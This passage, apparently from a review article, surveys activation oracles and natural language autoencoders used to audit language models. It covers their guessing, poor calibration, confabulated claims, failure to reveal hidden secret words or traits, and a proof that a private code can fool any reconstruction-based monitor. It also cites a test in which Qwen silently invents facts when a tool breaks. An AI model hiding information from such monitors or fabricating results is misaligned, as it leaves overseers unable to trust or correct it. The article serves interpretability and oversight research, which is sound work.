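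The same argument applies to activation oracles. An oracle could do well in training through what researchers call text inversion, which means rebuilding the target's text from the activations and then answering as the dataset's labeler would. For example, when the training statement is "The city of Paris is in Italy", the training answer to "Is this statement true?" is "No" because the dataset labels it false, whether or not the target represents it as false. An oracle that translates the activations and one that inverts the text answer differently only when the target has information that the text does not reveal, and those are the cases auditors care about.

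In a summary of the oracle work, Anthropic adds that an oracle may draw conclusions that the target has not. For example, a target may have picked up several clues about a user without combining them into the prediction that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to report nationality might make that prediction from the same clues, and an auditor would wrongly attribute it to the target.

Oracles may still answer honestly. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training on easy questions would lead to honest answers on hard ones, because the predictor already represents what is going on and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer. But they argued that nothing guarantees this. The Taboo results are evidence for the hopeful view, since an oracle cannot find a secret word by reconstructing a text that does not contain it. However, the experimenters had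 planted those words, so they could check the oracle's answers. They would have no known answer to check against if an oracle reported an intention that nobody had planted.

### Absent, unread or guessed

An oracle may give a wrong answer because the information is absent from the activation. No reader could recover it in that case, so the auditor has to try another token or layer. For example, an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B had 6% accuracy on the Taboo task with activations from halfway through the target model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. A probe trained on labeled examples can help show whether the information is there.

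The activation may also contain the information without the oracle's answer reflecting it. In that case, changing the oracle, or how the auditor extracts an answer from it, can help.

The oracle may also have guessed from the wording of the question or from general knowledge. This failure is the hardest to notice because a guess can be correct. Researchers can detect it by asking the same question of a model that has no access to the activations.

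### Answers that need no activations

In September 2025, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues released the first thorough test for guessing, published as *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They define privileged information as information available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. Their target models were Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. They used questions that earlier work had used to show that such methods succeed, which asked for facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a product's maker.

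For Llama, a model trained with the LatentQA method answered 64% of questions correctly from the activations, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the input text and the question. For Ministral, the model given the text scored 68% and the LatentQA model 61%. The researchers also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations and gave the rebuilt text to ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64%. The LatentQA model could therefore have got its score by recovering the input text, though this doesn't show that it did. The benchmark was thus no evidence that the model had read anything from the activations beyond the input text.

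To test for facts that only the target had learned, they then invented people, wrote biographies of them and trained the target on the biographies. When the biographies used invented foods, sports and countries, the LatentQA model scored zero on all six attributes. This is a hard test, because the LatentQA model has to produce a word it has never encountered. In an easier version, they used real foods and countries but shuffled them among the people, so that a name gave no clue, and accuracy was between 0% and 8%. The answers matched the original, unshuffled attributes better than they matched the ones the target had learned, which suggests that the LatentQA model was guessing from the names.

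The clearest evidence of guessing came when the researchers taught the invented facts to the oracle instead of the target. An oracle that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored about zero, but the LatentQA model averaged 27% because it reported its own knowledge as the target's.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. The oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the attributes, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. The oracles can therefore recover some information from the activations, but it is hard to say why they miss so much. The open targets correctly answered more than 80% of direct questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The activations for a bare name may not contain the facts, in which case no oracle could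 recover them from those activations.

Oracles also do poorly on more practical questions. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found that the released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and gave confident but made-up answers when asked for detail. Text inversion could explain many of their apparent successes.

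Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attributed part of the problem to the LatentQA questions, which ask about details of a prompt that may not be recoverable from the activations. Training on such questions rewards guessing. In their replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part whose answer might be found in the activations from the first part but should not be clear from its text. On a benchmark where 0 is chance, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using activations from five neighbouring layers, training on the target's own writing and strengthening the inserted activations raised it further, to 0.435. They still describe the gain in capability as marginal. They report that the oracles hallucinate often and that, in many settings, reading the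 target's written reasoning gives the same insight.

Activations did help in one case. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, which was better than Qwen3-8B did when it answered the same question from the full text. With only the last token's activation, the oracle scored 1.26. However, having more activations does not always let an oracle match a model that reads text. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* received activations from every layer of the target for up to 2,048 tokens, and it still scored below an outside model that read only transcripts.

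### Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

Most oracles start as copies of their targets, on the theory that a model is well placed to interpret its own activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) tested this by training different models to explain the same target. In one task, the models described what a feature of Llama-3.1-8B responds to, given only the feature's direction, and a model judge compared each description with an existing label. The models also described full activations, which they had not been trained on, and the researchers measured how well a simulator could predict activations from those descriptions.

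| Model trained to explain Llama-3.1-8B | Match with feature labels (0–100) | Simulator score on full activations (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with no prior alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with prior alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |

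The target beat Qwen and the much larger Llama, but its close relatives did about as well. Whether the explainer's activations resemble the target's seems to matter more than whether the explainer is the target. The last two rows support this. The 70-billion-parameter model's scores rose sharply when the researchers first trained a conversion from the target's activations to its own. Similarly, when Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it got no more than 20% right on any of their six kinds of question.

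Li, Guo and colleagues also used questions that experiments could answer. They ran Qwen3-8B on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced an internal activation with one from the same phrase with "Rome" in place of "Paris", and recorded whether the next word changed and, if so, to what. After training to predict these outcomes, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54.1%. In another task, the explainer saw a multiple-choice question containing a hint and had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%, although neither received any activations. Without training, Qwen scored below 9% on both tasks.

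These experiments partly solve the problem of known answers. The researchers did not need to know in advance what replacing an activation would do, because they could run the target and find out. Researchers can then train an explainer on facts about the target that no person could have supplied. This works for questions about causes and effects inside the model, but no comparable experiment settles whether a target believes it is being tested.

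But using a copy also makes guessing harder to detect. A copy shares most of the target's knowledge, so its own answer to a question is usually a good guess at the target's, which raises its score on ordinary questions. The guess becomes unreliable when the target has learned something that the copy has not, as with the invented biographies.

### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their oracles often answer when they should not, because nothing in the training teaches them to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, May 2026) compared five ways to obtain a confidence score. The comparison used the Taboo task with 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle, or 6,000 trials for each method and oracle.

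A score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The researchers also used AUROC to measure how well each score separates correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares three ways of getting a confidence score: asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100, sampling 20 answers and counting how many agree, and having the oracle score each of the 20 possible words.

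| Target | Correct, free answer | Correct, scoring the 20 words | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, scoring the 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle output "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's stated confidence was higher on average when its answer was wrong. In one pair of trials where the secret word was "blue", the Qwen oracle gave 100% confidence for both a correct answer and an incorrect one. Agreement among samples gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

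The accuracy columns show that the oracle often fails to write a word it can identify from the activation. Almost every wrong free answer contained none of the 20 words. Instead, the oracle guessed "secret" or "password", often copying the word from the question, or wrote nothing. On those same trials, scoring the 20 words directly found the right one between a third and half of the time. Without activations, no method could have been right more than 5% of the time overall.

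Bauer and colleagues saw something similar with yes-or-no questions. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUROC of 0.83. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly compares the strengths of the answers "evaluation" and "deployment" to find out which setting a target believes it is in. It asks the question with the options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes last.

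An auditor can score possible answers only if they can list them. Someone looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list and must use another method, such as checking whether repeated samples agree. In a Taboo test by Bauer and colleagues, 47% of answers were correct overall. When they kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, 94% were correct, but four fifths of the questions went unanswered. Agreement measures only consistency, so it does little to catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

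### Oracles that learn not to report something

In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva showed in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training can produce such an oracle. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained a separate oracle on each target model's activations, using the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues.

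The opposite happened. On the targets that gave hints and had no other training mixed in, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a target with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a target with the same secret. Counting near misses, the figures were 99%, 86% and 51%. When Bersia and Gaintseva built a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The differences were smaller for targets trained to refuse all requests for the word, where every oracle did worse.

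Bersia and Gaintseva's 94% is far above the 41% that Torrielli and colleagues measured for the same model. Bersia and Gaintseva took activations from the target's replies, some of which contained clues, so their oracle may sometimes have worked out the answer from those clues. That can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle also did well when the target was repeating uninformative text.

Even in the oracles that failed, a probe could identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations at layer 33 of 36. The word's rank among possible outputs fell mainly in the later layers, and removing the extra trained weights from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the rank. The oracles were often confident in the wrong word, so an auditor could not have relied on low confidence scores to detect the errors.

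A likely cause is that the hidden word left a trace in every training activation, whatever the question was. A signal that is always present doesn't help predict the answer, so training doesn't teach the oracle to report it. If so, the problem should extend to any constant trait of the target, not just secret words. *activation oracles significantly underperform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results consistent with this. Its two targets had odd habits, one concerning Italian food and the other military submarines, and oracles trained on these targets rarely identified the habit.

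The remedy is to train the oracle on a version of the model from before it acquired the behaviour. According to the LessWrong post, such a version may not exist, because some behaviours emerge during pretraining. Also, an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is cannot tell which earlier version is free of it.

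## Explanations scored by how well a model rebuilds the activation

Researchers can train a natural language autoencoder (NLA) without the known answers needed to train an activation oracle. The verbalizer's description of an activation scores higher the more closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from that description alone. The verbalizer therefore learns to write for the reconstructor, and the score does not depend on whether the description is true.

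### The round trip

Both models start as copies of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the target's activation at a placeholder in the verbalizer's prompt, as with an oracle, but before the first layer instead of partway through. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a shortened copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the target's activation.

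Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here *h* is an activation, *z* is the verbalizer *V*'s explanation of it, and *R(z)* is the reconstructor's estimate of *h* based on *z*. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so an NLA, like the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, receives an activation's direction but not its original length.

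The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the loss with that of a system that ignores its input and always guesses the average activation, *h̄*:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.5. If the NLA rebuilds them as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the squared error is 0.18 for each, and the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

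### One training step

In each step, a program draws a batch of activations, and the verbalizer writes several explanations of each one. The reconstructor turns each explanation back into an activation, and the program computes the errors. Both models learn from these errors, but in different ways.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It takes the explanation as input, and training adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error between its output and the true activation. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because it affects the error only through the words it picks, and a word can't change by a small amount. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with smaller errors earning larger rewards. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which compares explanations of the same activation. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3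 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and does not push the other two either way.

The target activation never changes. Within a training step, the verbalizer's reward is also computed with the reconstructor held fixed, although the verbalizer and reconstructor adapt to each other over many steps.

### Keeping the text readable

An untrained copy of the target produces nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Some early runs that started this way ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, a step called a warm start.

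Claude reads a passage that breaks off at a random point and is prompted to summarize the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, which stops at "Annals of the Jos", Claude listed the formal style of a historical chronicle, the cabinet meeting the story had reached, and the need to finish the name "Joseon". The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the target's activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

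Claude never sees the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the target represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and that the summaries introduce unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists to the end of training.

The other safeguard, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is a penalty during reinforcement learning that grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The verbalizer can still find better descriptions, but it loses some reward when it drifts from its original way of writing.

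Each doubling of the number of training steps then adds about the same amount to the FVE. The three NLAs for Claude models ended with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

### What improved and what did not

Those three NLAs, which Anthropic described in May 2026, were for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation implied by the text. Explanations became more informative on these tasks as training went on, but some of the gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA already scored 83% before reinforcement learning and improved only to 86%.

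The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three and the best results on four of the five tasks. The target models differ too much for a firm comparison, but this mismatch between FVE and task results is a reason not to use FVE to rank NLAs for different models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a language model given the whole input text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results track progress within a training run and don't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

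Writing quality fell steadily during training, unsurprisingly, since nothing rewards it. The form of the reward also seems to affect it. The researchers had based the reward on the logarithm of the error, and in informal trials without the logarithm, the text was better written at the same FVE, although training took longer. Much of the text is also unnecessary for the score. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a small length penalty on Qwen3-8B made explanations about 40% shorter and lowered the FVE by only 0.015.

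The main advantage of an NLA over an oracle is that nobody has to think of the right question. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message entirely in English. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples.

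### True themes and false details

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations into separate claims and check each against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named people, places or things, and 24% of those about finer details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA explanation included the name of a real chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage never mentioned.

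With more training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that for an NLA trained on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. That NLA's FVE was 0.70, higher than the Opus 4.6 NLA's 0.61. The two studies used different judges and scoring rules, so their rates are not directly comparable, but an NLA can clearly have a high FVE even when most of its claims are false. Even an NLA whose warm-start summaries were deliberately false reached an FVE of 0.68.

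One practical filter is to look for claims that repeat across tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several of those tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic says in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that it also tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. All these rates are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. There are no such rates for claims about what the target is thinking, which are the claims an auditor wants.

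### The reconstructor as a fact-checker

The reconstructor could also be used to check individual claims. A claim is grounded if deleting it from the explanation makes the rebuilt activation worse. False claims should contribute little to the reconstruction, since they don't match anything in the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text also hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both patterns were noisy within any single transcript. They conclude that the reconstructor is "only a weak per-claim verifier".

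A false claim can be grounded because it still carries information. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which may be enough for the reconstruction. Some parts of an explanation also affect the reconstruction much more than others. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites earlier work on three-paragraph explanations in which the last paragraph describes the final token. Deleting that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two had almost no effect. An NLA trained to write only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67, against 0.70 for the full version. The broader paragraphs are probably more useful to an auditor, but training does little to make them accurate.

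*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues more generally that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does.

Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026) tests an independent version of the method on Qwen3-8B, using oracle-style training data instead of summaries for the warm start. When the reconstructor was given a description of one of 1,000 activations, its output was closer to that activation than to any other in the pool 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions often got the content wrong. For a text in which Alice gave apples to Bob, one description had a girl called Sarah giving away marbles.

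Chalnev also compared the descriptions with probes on six yes-or-no tasks, using a language model to answer from the description. The probes did better on all six. On sentiment, a probe on the last token's activation was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for answers from the description. In sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the correct answer, although a probe could read its first digit from the same activation every time, so the verbalizer was leaving out information that the activation contained. Chalnev also warns of the opposite error, in which the verbalizer, like an oracle, infers an answer that the target model had not computed.

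### Changing a rhyme by editing its explanation

A stronger test is to change the explanation and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the man who grabs a carrot, where the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt activations gives a direction, which they added to the target's real activation at the line break:

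$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the edit. At 0.5 and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some other lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

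Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The mixed results for Opus 4.6 may therefore be partly due to the choice of layer.

The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the added direction might make "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. To address this, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When they edited the explanation to change the reward for even numbers to a penalty, odd numbers became much more common, although the edit didn't specify which number to give.

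Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before it chooses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes a weaker reading, in which the added direction carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt with the same content. On this reading, the activation influences the choice but need not be a belief. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

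### Tests based on auditing questions

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) tested NLAs on questions closer to those an auditor would ask in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The target model was Qwen3-8B, and the baseline NLA used activations from layer 24 of 36. They trained each version three times from different random starting points, for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning.

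One group of tests concerned things a model may pick up from a text but fail to report when asked: the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen3-8B answered such questions from either the document or the NLA's explanations of a few of its own activations. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings that Bazzani and Mossing tried. The explanations clearly gave Qwen information that it could not get from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read only the text, so a more capable reader could find the information there. An NLA for a model as capable as Opus 4.8 would need harder tests.

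Another test measured whether a judge could tell from the NLA's explanation why Qwen had made a mistake. Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the correct answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong answer in the last. The square had misled Qwen if it chose the marked answer but answered correctly once the square was removed, but not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was given 48 labeled explanations as examples. It read the NLA's explanation at the last square and estimated whether the square had misled Qwen. The test had 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty.

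The third test was for silent fabrication. Qwen received clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, that a broken tool made impossible. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where it reliably invented the missing fact without admitting it. The judge then checked whether explanations of activations from the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, this check produced false alarms about 1% of the time. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

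They also ran several simpler tests, including the Taboo task, in which the target model hides a secret word, and a search for concepts they had inserted into Qwen's activations.

### More layers, more positions and fewer false claims

An NLA that receives one activation from one layer cannot describe what the target represents elsewhere. The baseline NLA revealed certain secret words, including "snow" and "ship", more reliably from early-layer activations than from layer 24, though it was trained only on layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave the verbalizer activations from layers 8 through 35, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. The new version was better at finding those words and the added concepts, and about as good or better on everything else.

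They also gave it a summary of the earlier tokens in the text. The summary is a weighted average of their activations, in which tokens more relevant to the current one count for more:

$$z_t = \sum_{s<t} w_s\, W_V h_s, \qquad w_s \propto \exp\big(\tau \cos(h_t,\, W_K h_s)\big)$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the current layer-24 activation, *h<sub>s</sub>* is an earlier one, cos measures how closely two directions match, and *W<sub>V</sub>*, *W<sub>K</sub>* and *τ* are learned. This improved the results for a book's historical period but left the other scores about the same.

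A simpler design supplied the activations of 12 consecutive tokens directly. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word from the text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. Bazzani and Mossing then trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the NLA. An NLA could therefore get most of its score by quoting the text, without describing anything the target had computed.

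To reduce false claims, they added a judge to the last 50 rounds of training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and four possible continuations of it, and gave a score *s* from 1 to 9. The program added *β*(*s* − 5)/4 to the reward, with *β* set so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation. Claims became substantially more accurate, and only the detection of added concepts got notably worse. When the judge was used throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague instead. For example, it described a text promoting a university's Korean language program as an "academic event or presentation announcement". The judge also ignored claims about the target's inner state because it couldn't check them, so more accurate claims about the text don't guarantee more accurate claims about the target's thoughts.

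Combining many layers, earlier positions and the judge beat the baseline on most of the tests. An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing therefore averaged the activations over a stretch of text so that one explanation could cover all of it. On the Taboo task, averaging diluted the signal because the secret word showed up mainly at the start of the reply. For fabrication, it helped until the stretch became longer than the invented passage. Training on averaged activations reduced the loss on Taboo, but an auditor would still need to know roughly how widely the relevant signal is spread.

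### When longer training makes explanations less useful

Every test improved sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that the reconstruction kept getting better, but some of the tests got worse. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the results over 12 training runs, covering four versions of the NLA:

| Test | What the explanation should reveal | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
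| Taboo | The target's secret word | Kept improving for most of training |
| Added concepts | A concept inserted into the target's activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint caused a mistake | Little change |
| Blog author's age | The author's age group | Little change |
| Historical period | When a book was written | Declined |
| Mathematics | A plausible method for a problem the target solved without writing out its reasoning | Declined |

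The tests that barely changed may require information that the activations do not contain. Whether a hint misled Qwen depends on what it would have done without the hint, and its activations may hold little information about that. *Would this change your answer?* likewise found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changing the prompt would affect a model.

The declining scores are more troubling, because the explanations had contained the information earlier in training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information didn't improve the reconstruction enough to be kept. Explanations have a length limit, and a sentence about how the target solved a problem may do less to rebuild a layer-24 activation than another phrase quoted from the question, so with enough training the phrase replaces the sentence. A team that picked the NLA checkpoint with the highest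 FVE could then get one that is worse for some audits than a much earlier checkpoint from the same run.

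## Whether text that works for a machine reader also informs a person

A verbalizer learns to write text that a reconstructor can use, but the people and models that use its explanations in an audit took no part in that training. The text helps these auditors only if they can draw true conclusions from it.

### What makes an output legible

Legibility is easy to confuse with good prose. A paragraph can be clear and grammatical and still leave its reader with a false belief. It is more useful to define legibility by what the reader gets right. An output *z* is legible to a reader *r* on a question *q* if the reader answers the question correctly more often with the output than without it:

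$$L_r(z, q) = P(r \text{ is right about } q \text{ with } z) - P(r \text{ is right about } q \text{ without } z)$$

Suppose an auditor who reads only transcripts can tell 60% of the time whether a target model believed a conversation was a test. If explanations raise this to 75%, their legibility to that auditor on that question is 0.15. If misleading explanations lower it to 45%, their legibility is −0.15. The definition applies equally to people and language models. A reconstructor returns an activation instead of an answer, so the equivalent of higher accuracy is a smaller error with the text than without it.

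An output can be legible to a person, to a machine, to both or to neither:

| | Informs a person | Does not inform a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Informs the machine reader** | Explanations that mention a test | Garbled text from some early NLA runs |
| **Does not inform the machine reader** | General paragraphs that a reconstructor barely uses | A closing sentence that is the same in every explanation |

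Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model grade whether NLA explanations showed Claude Opus 4.6 suspecting that it was being evaluated. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time. The explanations also mentioned tests more often on test transcripts than on ordinary use, as one would expect if they were true, though the graders' agreement alone doesn't show that they are.

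In the runs without a warm start, the FVE rose even though the text was garbled and no person could have learned anything from it. Some explanations open with general paragraphs from which a person could learn the subject of the text, although reconstruction barely depends on them. Another language model could also learn the subject from these paragraphs, so whether text is legible to a machine depends on which machine reads it.

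### Why a machine and a person may learn different things

Text that works for a machine reader may fail to inform a person because it contains a private code, meaning wording that one particular reader learned to interpret in training. For example, if training leads a verbalizer and its reconstructor to use "mirror" for a lantern, the reconstructor will recover the lantern, but a person will picture a mirror. An independent reader, one that did not train with the verbalizer, will also interpret the word as a mirror. Researchers can therefore look for a private code by giving the same text to an independent reader.

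Two readers can also take the same words in their ordinary sense and infer different things. For example, a reconstructor may use the wrongly named Korean chronicle only to infer the text's subject, while a person may conclude that the text mentions the chronicle. Using a different reconstructor would not expose this problem, because any model that knows some Korean history can infer the subject from the false name.

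Sometimes length is the only thing that keeps a person from using the text. To decide whether a transcript shows suspicion of a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use explanations at 50 randomly chosen tokens. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so a person would need more than an hour to read the explanations for one transcript. A model can summarise them, but then the person depends on the summary.

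Format can be an obstacle for machine readers too. The logit lens, an older method, turns an activation into a list of words that the target might output next. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that these lists do markedly better on one benchmark when a language model first turns them into concepts.

### A swap that no reconstruction score can detect

In that paper, from October 2026, Kevin Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can rule out a private code. The idea behind the proof comes from the philosopher David Lewis's work on games in which one player sends a signal and another acts on it. The players' convention determines what a signal means, and a different signal would work just as well if both players adopted it.

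Suppose an NLA has only two activations to describe. In (1, 0) the target takes the conversation for a test, and in (0, 1) it takes it for real use. The verbalizer writes "test" for one and "real" for the other. Now exchange the two words in everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor exchange them back before it does anything else:

| Activation | Original text | Text after the swap | Rebuilt activation in both cases |
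|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a test | "test" | "real" | (0.7, 0.3) |
| (0, 1), real use | "real" | "test" | (0.3, 0.7) |

The swap leaves the squared error at 0.18 for each activation and the FVE at 0.64, but it makes a person who was right about every activation wrong about all of them.

The same holds for any consistent way of rewriting texts, so long as no two texts become the same. Call the rewriting *σ* and its reversal *σ*<sup>−1</sup>. The new verbalizer applies *σ* to what the old one, *V*, would have written, and the new reconstructor applies *σ*<sup>−1</sup> before doing what the old one, *R*, did:

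$$R'(V'(h)) = R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h))$$

The rebuilt activation is the same for every *h*, so any score that compares it with the original is too. Denamganaï also proves that a monitor reading the rewritten text performs exactly as well as one that reads the original text but gives every word its swapped meaning. A monitor's performance can stay the same under every possible rewriting only if it doesn't depend on what the words mean. After a random rewriting, the text is no more useful to a monitor than text about something else.

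The proof shows only what could happen, and Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and legibility may still go together in the NLAs that training produces. The usual training recipe also favours ordinary English in ways the reconstruction score doesn't capture, because the warm start and the penalty for drifting from its style discourage a wholesale swap of words. But these safeguards help only if the warm-start summaries are true.

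### An NLA that started from false statements

Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm-start summaries. Claude wrote its usual guesses for one NLA, but for the other they told it to replace each guess with related nonsense. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile art, Claude falsely wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century.

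Claude Opus 4.8 then split the finished explanations into claims and judged whether each was plausible, meaning true of the text, with partial credit for partly true claims.

| Warm-start summaries | FVE after the warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
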